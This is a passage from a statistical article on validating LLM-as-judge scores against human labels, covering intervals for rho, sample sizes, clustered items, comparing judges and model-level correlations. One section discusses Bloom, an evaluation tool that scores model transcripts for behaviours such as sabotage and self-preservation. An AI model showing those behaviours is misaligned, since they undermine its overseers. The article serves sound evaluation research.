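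This rule is demanding. With ten trials, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.96 for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.85. IQWiG examined 21 publications on bowel and breast cancer and found none that consistently met recognized quality standards. Two studies of disease-free survival in early colon cancer found high correlations, but IQWiG didn't accept them as proof because their reliability was low.

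Later users have sometimes neglected the confidence limits. The English summary, IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), states the rule as a correlation of at least 0.85 and mentions the lower confidence limit only in a footnote. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* applies the cut-offs to the correlation coefficients rather than to their confidence limits. It also uses them for correlations across individual patients, while acknowledging that nobody had formally established them for that purpose. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* handles the uncertainty better, with a separate grade, "medium+", for correlations of at least 0.85 whose confidence interval extended below 0.85 or was missing.

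*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls these thresholds arbitrary, and IQWiG's own report says that no threshold is generally accepted. IQWiG's current handbook, *General Methods* (2025), repeats this and gives no numerical cut-off in its section on surrogates.

There is no reason to think 0.85 is the right threshold for judges, but the form of the rule would suit them well. With 100 items, a judge would need an observed correlation of about 0.90 to count as valid, and a correlation below about 0.58 would count as evidence that the judge is not valid. With 40 items, any correlation between about 0.50 and 0.92 would be inconclusive, yet almost all of these would be statistically significant in a test against zero.

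For unclear cases, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value* defines this as the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a non-zero effect on the real outcome. If the whole 95% interval for a new drug's effect on the surrogate lies beyond that threshold, and the validation study is highly reliable, the result can still count as proof of a benefit. If only the 80% interval does, it counts as an indication. A mediocre surrogate can thus support a decision when the observed effect is large. Similarly, a judge with a moderate correlation might be good enough to choose between two models only if their scores are far apart.

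## How uncertain a correlation from 40 or 100 items is

The worked example's rho of 0.48 on 100 answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. A short formula gives such an interval using only rho and the number of items.

### An interval for one correlation

Adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly when a correlation is high. A rho of 0.86 is only 0.14 below the maximum of 1, so its interval should extend further below it than above. The Fisher transformation from the previous section solves this by converting the correlation to a scale with no upper limit, where sampling errors are roughly symmetrical. The interval is calculated on that scale, and its ends are then converted back to correlations.

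On the transformed scale, Pearson's correlation has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Rho is slightly noisier, especially when it is high, and Bonett and Wright proposed a formula in 2000 that allows for this:

standard error = √( (1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3) )

The example's rho is 0.481 to three decimals, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Transform rho: ½ × ln(1.481 / 0.519) ≈ 0.525.
2. Calculate the standard error: √(1.116 / 97) ≈ 0.107.
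3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.315 and 0.735.
4. Convert both ends back with (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1), where z is the transformed value. The 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.63.

The same steps give these intervals for other results:

| Observed rho | 40 items | 100 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.02 to 0.56 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.71 | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.42 to 0.57 |
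| 0.7 | 0.47 to 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.75 |

A rho of 0.5 on 40 items could come from a judge whose scores correlate only weakly with the human labels or from one whose scores correlate strongly. The Swiss company-registry study found a rho of 0.752 on 40 items, which has a confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.87.

### How many items to label

Near the estimate, a small step on the Fisher scale changes rho by 1 − rho² times as much. The number of items needed for an interval that extends about h on each side is therefore

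n ≈ 3 + (1.96 / h)² × (1 − rho²)² × (1 + rho²/2)

| Expected rho | ±0.15 | ±0.10 | ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 | 340 | 1,330 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 250 | 980 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 130 | 500 |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. Nobody knows rho before collecting the labels, so it is safer to plan with the lowest value that seems likely.

Researchers also have to choose between labelling more items and using more raters per item. Suppose they can collect 120 labels, one rater has a reliability of 0.6, and the judge's true correlation with the consensus is 0.70. Labelling 40 items three times each gives a higher raw correlation, about 0.63 against 0.54 for 120 items labelled once. But after correction for attenuation, the estimate has a margin of about ±0.23 with 40 items and about ±0.18 with 120. Spreading the labels over more items is better here, although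 some items still need a second label so that researchers can estimate reliability. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough.

Choosing the items carefully may also help. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derive a bound on the number of human labels needed to estimate the intraclass correlation between judge and humans, a measure that can also take differences in level into account. Of the seven ways of selecting items they tested, the best improved precision by up to 41% over random selection. However, a sample chosen to include many very good and very bad answers can have a higher correlation than the full collection, so the analysis has to allow for how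 the items were selected.

In some fields, more labels are hard to get at any price. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) covers judges for code in COBOL and other old programming languages, where experts and human-labelled data are scarce. The researchers warn of a circular process in which organisations use unverified judges to assess models and so reinforce the judges' mistakes.

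### When most labels are the same

The Bonett–Wright formula uses only rho and the number of items, so it gives the same interval no matter how unevenly people use the grades. Pohle and colleagues trace this kind of formula to a 1957 approximation that assumes normally distributed data, and cite work from 2002 showing that such formulas are inaccurate.

Heavy ties can make the error large. Suppose people find ten faulty answers among 100, and the judge also flags ten, seven of which are faulty. Rho is 0.67, and the Bonett–Wright interval runs from 0.53 to 0.77. But this result depends almost entirely on 13 answers, the ten faulty ones and the three false alarms. If the judge had caught six faulty answers instead of seven and still flagged ten, rho would have been 0.56.

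The variance estimators that Pohle and colleagues propose take this into account. They use the observed data, ties included, to estimate how strongly each item pulls the coefficient up or down, and then average the squares of those pulls. With two grades on each side, the calculation is short. Let u and v be an item's human and judge scores, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The item's pull is

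uv − rho × (u² + v²) / 2

In the example, a faulty or flagged answer has a rescaled score of 3, and any other answer has −1/3.

| Type of answer | Count | Pull | Pull squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 7 | 3.00 | 9.0 |
| Missed fault or false alarm | 6 | −4.04 | 16.3 |
| Sound and not flagged | 87 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The average squared pull over the 100 answers is 1.61, so rho has a standard error of √(1.61 / 100), or 0.127. Dividing by 1 − rho² converts this to the Fisher scale and gives 0.228, about twice the Bonett–Wright value of 0.112. The interval becomes 0.34 to 0.85.

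With less lopsided labels, the correction can be tiny. For the worked example's three grades, the same method gives a standard error of 0.109 instead of 0.107, and the interval is still 0.30 to 0.63.

Pohle and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated data, drawing 1,000 samples for each condition and checking how often a 90% interval contained the true value. The simulated data closest to coarse labels were counts with an average of one, where 92% of the values were 0, 1 or 2. With 50 items and the Fisher transformation, the intervals for the grade correlation contained the true value in 88% to 89% of samples. For very skewed counts with a true correlation of 0.8, coverage was only 83% with 50 items and 86% with 800. They didn't simulate scales with only two or three grades, so it would be optimistic to expect exact coverage from 50 labels that are nearly all the same. They provide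 an R package for the calculations.

The bootstrap is a more general alternative. It draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes rho, repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. Each answer keeps its human label and judge score, so the ties stay in the data. In large samples, the bootstrap gives about the same standard error as the estimators of Pohle and colleagues.

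A bootstrap interval can be much wider than one from a formula even when ties are not the main problem. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small language models score 300 answers from 0 to 100. For the judge Qwen2.5-7B, Pearson's correlation with the average human score was 0.340, with a bootstrap interval from 0.178 to 0.491. The usual formula for normally distributed data gives about 0.24 to 0.44.

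In small samples, rare labels can leave rho undefined in some bootstrap resamples. If four of 40 answers are faulty, about 1.5% of resamples contain no faulty answer, so rho can't be computed for them. With two faulty answers among 20, the figure is 12%. Perfect agreement causes a worse problem. If the judge flags exactly the ten answers that people call faulty, rho is 1 in every resample where it is defined, so the interval has zero width. The estimators of Pohle and colleagues also give a standard error of zero in this case. Reporting the judge's error rates with exact intervals is more informative. For example, catching ten faults out of ten is compatible with missing up to 31% of faults in the long run.

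### Ten scenarios counted as 40 observations

Everything so far assumes that the items are independent. They often aren't, because researchers score several answers to the same question, or score the same answer on several criteria.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues calculated rho in their study of business advice from 40 pairs of scores, which came from only ten scenarios, each scored on four criteria. If the judge misinterprets a scenario, its scores may differ from the managers' on all four criteria. The 40 pairs then contain less information than pairs from 40 separate scenarios would. Having 16 managers rate each scenario makes the average labels more reliable but doesn't increase the number of scenarios.

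Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, which converts the number of observations into an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar observations from the same cluster are. For a rank correlation, the similarity that matters is in the pulls described above, because scores can be similar within a scenario without the judge's errors being similar. The business study doesn't give this figure, but its rho of 0.715 would have the following intervals for different values:

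| ICC | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.49 to 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.40 to 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.28 to 0.91 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.07 to 0.94 |

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also report rho for each criterion, which avoids counting a scenario four times but leaves only ten observations per result. Rho ranged from 0.915 (rough interval 0.59 to 0.98) for the quality of the justification to 0.530 (−0.20 to 0.88) for whether the advice was practical. The researchers attribute the lower value to both the judge and the managers giving nearly every scenario a high score on that criterion. This is plausible, but with ten scenarios the gap could also be chance. The p-value for the difference is about 0.11 if the two results are treated as independent.

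The bootstrap can account for clusters if it resamples whole clusters instead of single scores. In the business study, each draw would take a scenario with all four of its scores. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) resamples its base items, never the altered versions made from them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) resamples 135 whole submissions to get an interval for the kappa of one of its judges. Tiwari, by contrast, resampled single answers, although the 300 answers came from only 100 questions. If a judge tends to make similar errors on all three answers to a question, the effective sample size is somewhere between 100 and 300, and the intervals should be wider than those the paper reports.

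Resampling clusters works well only when there are enough of them. With ten scenarios, the resulting interval will tend to be too narrow, and the only real solution is to label more scenarios. (When the question is how well a judge ranks models, the models themselves may be the units to resample.)

### Comparing two judges: the validation of Bloom

Bloom, a tool Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or self-preservation. It generates scenarios that might bring out the behaviour and has a model act them out. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rho with the human scores, 0.86,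 followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

The approximate 95% intervals for the correlation are 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5. Both judges' scores clearly correlate with the labels, and even the low end of the Opus interval is fairly high. But the transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with only about three transcripts each, and a judge that scores one transcript badly may score the others for that behaviour badly for the same reason. The true uncertainty could therefore be greater than these intervals show.

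Some judges' scores for the same transcript change from run to run, which adds to the uncertainty. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score 50 transcripts five times each, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, but GPT-5's scores varied considerably. A rho based on one GPT-5 score per transcript therefore depends partly on chance. Averaging several scores would reduce this effect, but it wouldn't make up for having few transcripts. A consistent judge can also agree poorly with humans. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of the answers the same score in all three runs, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.275.

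The intervals for Opus and Sonnet overlap between 0.72 and 0.87, but overlap is a poor test of whether the data can separate the two judges. Even with separate samples, two estimates are unlikely to both be off by their full margin of error in opposite directions. If both have the same standard error, a difference of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but their 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.9. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, the same judge had a rho of 0.807 on one model's 30 analogies and 0.502 on another's. The intervals, 0.59 to 0.91 and 0.15 to 0.74, overlap a good deal, but if the two sets are independent, the p-value for the difference is about 0.06.

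In Bloom's validation, both judges scored the same transcripts, and this makes the comparison more precise. If the sample happens to contain many transcripts that are hard to score, both correlations will tend to fall, and the difference between them will change less than either one. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin published a test in 1992 that allows for this. Write z₁ and z₂ for the two Fisher-transformed correlations with the human labels, r₁₂ for the correlation between the two judges, and m for the average of the two squared correlations with the labels. The test statistic is

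(z₁ − z₂) × √( (n − 3) / (2 × (1 − r₁₂) × h) )

where h = (1 − f × m) / (1 − m) and f = (1 − r₁₂) / (2 × (1 − m)), with f capped at 1.

For Opus and Sonnet, z₁ − z₂ is 0.320 and m is 0.651. If the two judges correlate with each other at 0.8, f is 0.287 and h is 2.33, so the statistic is 0.320 × √(37 / 0.932), or 2.02. The result depends heavily on that 0.8:

| Situation | p-value for the difference |
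|---|---|
| Each judge scores a different set of 40 transcripts | 0.17 |
| Same transcripts, judges correlate at 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Same transcripts, judges correlate at 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Same transcripts, judges correlate at 0.9 | 0.007 |

The test was designed for Pearson's correlation, and the p-values would be somewhat larger with rho. Gupta and colleagues say these two judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did, which suggests that one of the lower rows applies. Opus may well have a real advantage over Sonnet on this kind of transcript, even though the intervals overlap.

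If the original scores are available, a paired bootstrap is simpler and handles ties better. Each resample draws 40 transcripts with all their scores, calculates rho for both judges on those transcripts, and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the data show a difference between the judges. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to compare seven automated validators with panels of people. It reshuffles the human judges 1,000 times, each time scoring every validator against the same held-out people. On a French benchmark, five of the seven validators did worse than a panel of five people, and the intervals for those differences exclude zero.

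A small difference between two correlations may still not be significant when both judges score the same answers. In Tiwari's paper, the correlation with human scores was 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen, and the paper concludes that Qwen agrees better with people. Judging by the reported intervals, this difference would be significant only if the sampling errors of the two correlations were correlated at more than 0.9. There is much stronger evidence that Qwen's scores are closer to the human level. Its average error was 18.6 points against LLaMA's 27.7, and the intervals for these errors are far apart.

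### The best of eleven judges

The judge with the highest correlation in a sample has usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose several judges all have a population rho of 0.70. Some will do better than 0.70 on a particular sample and others worse, and a researcher who reports the best one will report a number that is too high. The next table shows roughly what the highest observed rho would be, assuming that the judges' sampling errors correlate at 0.5 because they score the same items:

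| Items | Best of 2 judges | Best of 5 | Best of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for this, since it treats the reported judge as if the researcher had chosen it in advance.

Researchers who select the judge with the highest rho can also pick the wrong one. Suppose one of ten judges has a population rho of 0.75 and the other nine have 0.65. Under the same assumption about sampling errors, a researcher who picks the highest rho on 40 items will choose a weaker judge about half the time. With 100 items this happens about one time in five, and with 400 it almost never happens.

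Picking the best judge also affects comparisons with it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests whether the median verdict of three language models beats the most accurate single judge. It never does, and on one dataset it is 12.8 points behind. The paper points out that choosing the most accurate judge on the same data gives that judge an advantage, so part of the gap may come from how the judge was chosen.

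In Bloom's case, luck probably explains only a small part of the result. The 11 judges were not equally good, since Gupta and colleagues considered two of them, OSS 120b and o4 mini, less suitable for the task. If all 11 had a true rho of 0.70, the best observed rho would rarely reach 0.86. Still, 0.86 is more likely to be too high than too low.

Tuning a judge's instructions on the labelled items has the same effect as choosing between judges, because each version of the prompt is another candidate. If a researcher tries 20 versions that all have a population rho of 0.70, and their sampling errors correlate at 0.8, the best one will reach about 0.77 on 40 items. Tuning can inflate the correlation further when someone reads the judge's mistakes and writes instructions to fix them, since some of those instructions will fit only the answers in the sample.

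Gupta and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem. They revised the judge's instructions repeatedly after reading transcripts, but hand-labelled the 40 validation transcripts only after the instructions were final. The 0.86 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well Opus 4.1 works with those instructions, apart from the small bias from selection, provided that none of the 40 transcripts had guided the revisions. The comparison between models is less fair because the revisions were based on the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Gupta and colleagues say this is probably part of the reason these two came out on top. Another model might have done as well with instructions written around its own mistakes.

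The remedy is to keep the labels used for choosing and tuning the judge separate from those used for the final estimate. Arawjo's rule is that researchers who combine human and automated scores should tune the judge on data that don't overlap with the human-labelled set used in the analysis. The labels for the final estimate should be for new items, because having different people grade the old answers would remove any fit to the first raters' quirks but leave the judge's instructions fitted to those answers. Items that share a question or scenario should all go in the same set, or the judge's developers will have seen part of the test.

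Using half of 100 labelled answers for tuning leaves 50 for the estimate, which widens the interval around a rho of 0.5 from 0.33–0.64 to about 0.24–0.69. An alternative is to include the selection in the bootstrap. In each resample, the researcher picks the best judge again and calculates its rho on the answers that the resample left out, about 37% of the total. The average of these rhos estimates how well the selected judge will do on new answers. This works when the choice is between fixed judges or prompts that a program can compare. If a person read all 100 answers while writing the instructions, the bootstrap can't correct for that, and only newly labelled items can provide a fair estimate.

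## Items, tasks or models: what is being correlated

Validation data often form a grid, in which several models answer the same tasks, and both the judge and people score every answer. Researchers can calculate four different correlations from such a grid, and papers describe all of them as correlation with human judgment:

| Correlation | Data that go into it |
|---|---|
| Across items | One model's answers to different tasks |
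| Within tasks | Different models' answers to the same task, with the results averaged over tasks |
| Pooled | Every answer in the grid, regardless of task and model |
| Model-level | Each model's average judge score and average human label |

Correlations computed across items, within tasks or on pooled data are all item-level, because each data point is a single answer. They can still differ greatly.

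### A judge that detects only difficulty

Suppose people grade three models from 1 to 5 on four tasks, two easy and two hard. A "difficulty judge" scores answers only by how hard the task is, so every answer to a task gets the same score. A "comparison judge" ignores difficulty and gives the better answers to each task a 3 and the worse ones a 2.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
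|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: model A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| People: model B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
| People: model C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Difficulty judge: every model | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Comparison judge: model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Comparison judge: model B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Comparison judge: model C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Spearman's rho comes out as follows:

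| Correlation | Difficulty judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Across model B's four answers | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Within tasks | Undefined | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Model-level | Undefined | 1.00 |

The difficulty judge has the higher pooled correlation, although it can't distinguish any two models on any task. The comparison judge orders the models perfectly, but it would look mediocre in a paper that reported only the pooled correlation.

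Real evaluators can achieve a pooled correlation in the same way. The 2024 translation metrics competition at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, included deliberately limited metrics called sentinels. One of them scored each translation using only the source text. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that this sentinel's pooled Pearson correlation with expert scores on English–German was 0.262. It ranked 13th of 26 metrics, ahead of BLEU (0.149), a well-known metric based on wording shared with a reference translation. Within each source segment, the sentinel's correlation was zero.

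Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, found a similar case among evaluators of web agents. A rule-based checker had a pooled correlation of 0.931 with the real success rates of four agents on four tasks. Giving every agent the task's average success rate as its score would have produced at least as high a correlation.

A larger dataset shows how much of a pooled correlation can come from differences between tasks. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The pooled correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from the scores. The two values are linked by

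pooled r = √(B₁ × B₂) × r between prompts + √(W₁ × W₂) × r within prompts

where B₁ and B₂ are the shares of the judge's and the reference scores' variance that lie between prompts, and W₁ and W₂ are the shares within them. Here 74% of the judge's variance and 81% of the reference variance lay between prompts. The within-prompt term is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts get good responses. A judge that gave every response its prompt's average reference score would have a pooled correlation of √0.81, or 0.90. (The reference scores came with the released data and may not be human grades, so the 0.47 doesn't measure how well GPT-5 agrees with people.)

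If a validation sample has only one answer per task, the correlation within tasks can't be separated from the correlation between tasks. A hundred labels would be enough to separate them if they covered two answers to each of 50 prompts. Bloom's validation had too few transcripts per behaviour to give a useful estimate of the correlation within each one, so its pooled rho may partly reflect that some behaviours appeared more strongly than others.

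The right correlation depends on the use. For picking the best of several answers to one prompt, only the within-task correlation matters. To find the worst answers in a large mixed collection, the judge must also detect that some tasks produce worse answers, and the pooled correlation includes that ability. For ranking models, the relevant correlation is between their average judge scores and their average human labels.

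### Why model-level correlations are so high

Averaging over many tasks removes most of the noise in single scores. Suppose that, after subtracting each task's average, lasting differences between models make up 10% of the variance in both the human labels and the judge's scores. The judge tracks those differences perfectly, but the rest of its variation has nothing to do with the human labels. The within-task correlation is then only 0.10. The correlation between averages over several tasks follows the Spearman–Brown formula, with tasks in place of raters and 0.10 as the reliability of a single task:

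| Tasks per model | Model-level correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The judge scores individual answers equally badly in every row. So a model-level correlation of 0.99 is no reason to trust its score for one answer, though the judge may still be useful for ranking models.

Judge bias doesn't average out over tasks. Suppose the judge also favours the style of some models, and this bias is unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation half that of the true differences between models. The model-level correlation then can't exceed 1 / √(1 + 0.25), or 0.89, however many tasks the models complete. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers with a baseline model's, was biased in this way towards long answers. When its developers corrected for length, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by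 people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

A judge can also order the models correctly on every task and still get their averages in the wrong order. Suppose people give model X grades of 5, 3 and 3 on three tasks, and model Y grades of 2, 4 and 4. X has the higher average, 3.67 against 3.33. If the judge gives X scores of 4, 3 and 3 and Y scores of 3, 4 and 4, it agrees with people about which model did better on each task, but it puts Y ahead overall because it understates X's lead on the first task. Viola proves a general version of this result, so even a perfect within-task correlation doesn't guarantee a correct model ranking.

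### The sample size is the number of models

A model-level correlation has one data point per model. Labelling more answers makes each point more precise, but the number of points stays the same. Three prominent examples have these approximate 95% intervals, from the Fisher transformation:

| Evaluator | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (2002) | 5 | 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.999 |
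| AlpacaEval (2024) | 38 | 0.98 (rho) | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Judge in the MAGAR study (2026) | 16 | 0.985 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The BLEU paper proposed the metric as a substitute for human judges partly because of that 0.99 correlation. Two of the five "systems" were human translators, which probably widened the range of quality. Viola calculates that even with a correlation of 0.99 over five systems, choosing between them by the metric can lose about a fifth of the human scale.

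The intervals assume that the models are independent draws from the population of models that the judge will later score. This assumption is doubtful when several of the models are versions of one another, or when the models scored later are much stronger.

The 2026 value comes from *MAGAR* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models on assembling mechanical parts in 3D software. Three experts and a language-model judge scored every model's outputs on the same 120 test items. The researchers averaged each model's scores before calculating the correlation, and they state that the correlation doesn't establish agreement on single outputs.

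The researchers' own system, MAGAR, has an average judge score of 2.82, and the next best has 1.81. MAGAR alone accounts for almost half of the variance in the judge's averages, but removing it would probably change the correlation little. If the other 15 models lie equally close to the line, their correlation is still about 0.97.

The correlation is weaker evidence that the judge gets small differences right. If the human averages are as widely spread as the judge's, with a standard deviation of 0.59, a correlation of 0.985 means that they scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The gap between two models is then uncertain by about 0.14. Wei and colleagues report that the judge gave MAGAR 2.82 and a simpler version of it 2.66, a gap of 0.16, which is hardly larger than that uncertainty. However, the judge may make similar errors on two versions of one system,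 which would make the comparison more precise.

### Resampling models as well as items

Researchers on text summarization worked on this uncertainty before language-model judges became common. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, started from a grid of summarization systems and input documents. They compared three versions of the bootstrap:

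1. Draw documents at random with replacement and keep all the systems.
2. Draw systems at random with replacement and keep all the documents.
3. Draw both, and use the scores of the drawn systems on the drawn documents.

Resampling only documents gives the uncertainty for these particular systems, while resampling systems allows for using the metric on new ones.

To test the intervals, they split the systems and documents of three datasets in half at random, calculated an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. They repeated this 1,000 times. For the system-level correlation, the 95% intervals contained the other half's value this often:

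| What the bootstrap draws | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend drawing both systems and documents, because the results come closest to 95%. That target is too strict for a confidence interval, since the correlation in the other half has its own sampling error. An accurate 95% interval for the population value would contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. Measured against 83%, the intervals are slightly too narrow when only systems are drawn, and about right or too wide when both are. Drawing only documents is clearly inadequate by either standard.

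When they drew both, the uncertainty was large. ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference, had a system-level tau interval from −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval. They calculated that the metric could be ranking between 9% and 54% of the pairs of systems incorrectly. The interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74, on the dataset with 58 systems, compared with SummEval's 16.

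Scoring more documents automatically doesn't solve this. A follow-up paper, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), calculated each system's average metric score from the full test set instead of only the human-labelled part. This narrowed the intervals from resampling systems by only 1% on one dataset and 6% on another.

### What translation researchers report now

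Translation researchers used to report Pearson's correlation across systems. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes how they moved away from it after work in 2020 showed that a few outlying systems can change its value greatly. They first replaced it with the share of system pairs that a metric orders as people do. This measure counts small and large differences equally, so it can penalize a metric for reversing two systems that people can't reliably tell apart.

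WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024 to fix this. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a one-sided p-value, which is low if the first system is clearly better and high if the second one is. The same test on the metric's scores gives another p-value. The measure is then

soft pairwise accuracy = average over pairs of (1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|)

Suppose the human p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55. The human and metric scores rank the two systems in opposite orders, but neither shows a clear difference, so the pair counts as 0.90 instead of 0. If the values are 0.02 and 0.30, the order is the same but the metric's evidence for it is much weaker, and the pair counts as 0.72. A metric that can't separate any systems has p-values near 0.5 and still scores at least about 0.5, so the measure isn't on the same scale as a correlation.

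For single translations, DiIanni and Deutsch proposed pairwise difference Pearson. It correlates the differences in human score with the differences in metric score for every pair of translations of the same source, using all sources together. The difficulty judge gets 0 because its differences are all zero, and the comparison judge gets 1. If a correlation is calculated separately for each source, and every translation of a sentence is perfect except one with a trivial error, that error becomes an extreme outlier and can determine the whole correlation. Combining the sources avoids this because the error is small relative to real mistakes elsewhere. A single very large error can still distort the result.

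DiIanni and Deutsch tested the new measure by treating repeat human annotations as if they were metric outputs. On English–German, it ranked the two sets of repeat annotations first and second, whereas pairwise accuracy with tie calibration ranked them fifth and eighth. If human annotators are better raters than the metrics, this result favours the new measure.

*Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that the 2026 WMT competition used both measures and that the best system-level result was 0.924. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* (2026) also separates the two levels, using tau-b within each source to assess how well a metric selects the best translation and soft pairwise accuracy to assess how well it ranks systems.

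### How the choice of items moves the number

The same judge can have very different correlations on different samples, because a correlation compares its errors with the spread of quality in the sample. Write r for the correlation in the full collection and u for the standard deviation of quality in the sample divided by that in the collection. If the judge's average score rises in a straight line with quality and its errors stay the same size, the variance that quality explains changes from r² to u²r², while the unexplained part stays at 1 − r². The sample then has a correlation of

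u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

| Correlation in the collection | Half the spread | 1.5 times the spread | Twice the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The formula shows how much a sample weighted towards very good and very bad answers can inflate a correlation. If quality follows a normal distribution, and half the sample comes from the best fifth of answers and half from the worst fifth, quality varies about 1.5 times as widely in the sample as in the full collection. A judge with a correlation of 0.50 in the collection then has one of 0.65 in the sample. In the 2021 summarization study, metrics generally had higher correlations on a dataset whose creators chose summaries to cover a range of automatic scores than on SummEval, which used a random sample. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the mix of good and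 bad summaries made the first dataset easier to score.

Researchers can correct the bias when they choose items by judge score, because the judge can score the whole collection. They can weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that items from the overrepresented extremes count for less.

Outright failures have a similar effect. In *SimuVerity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) validated an automated evaluator of engineering simulations against two experts on 30 candidates. Rho was 0.94, but the evaluator scored 12 of the candidates zero. If the experts had ranked all 12 below the rest and tied no candidates, an evaluator that only separated those 12 from the other 18 would have had a rho of 0.85. Zhang and colleagues also report a rho of 0.88 for the 18 candidates with nonzero scores. This is better evidence that the evaluator can rank working simulations, although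 with so few candidates the interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.96.

With frontier models, the spread shrinks instead. If a sample contains only answers from the best quarter of a normally distributed collection, its spread is about half that of the collection, and a correlation of 0.50 falls to about 0.27. The judge's errors may be as large as before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller. Harder tasks can restore some of the spread. In the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) call for an end to evaluation on easy test sets.

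The formula also applies to model-level correlations. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.98 across models of widely varying quality, from weak to excellent. Among a few leading models with a quarter of that spread, the correlation would be about 0.78, and with a tenth of the spread, about 0.44. Correcting these values back up to 0.98 would be a mistake for someone choosing among the leading models, because the judge has to rank models within that narrow spread.

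## How much correlation is enough to choose between models

Averaging many scores removes a judge's random errors but not its bias. The number of answers needed to choose between two models depends on the judge's correlation with quality and on the gap in quality between the models. If bias toward the worse model affects the judge's scores more than that gap does, no number of answers is enough.

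### If the judge's errors are only noise

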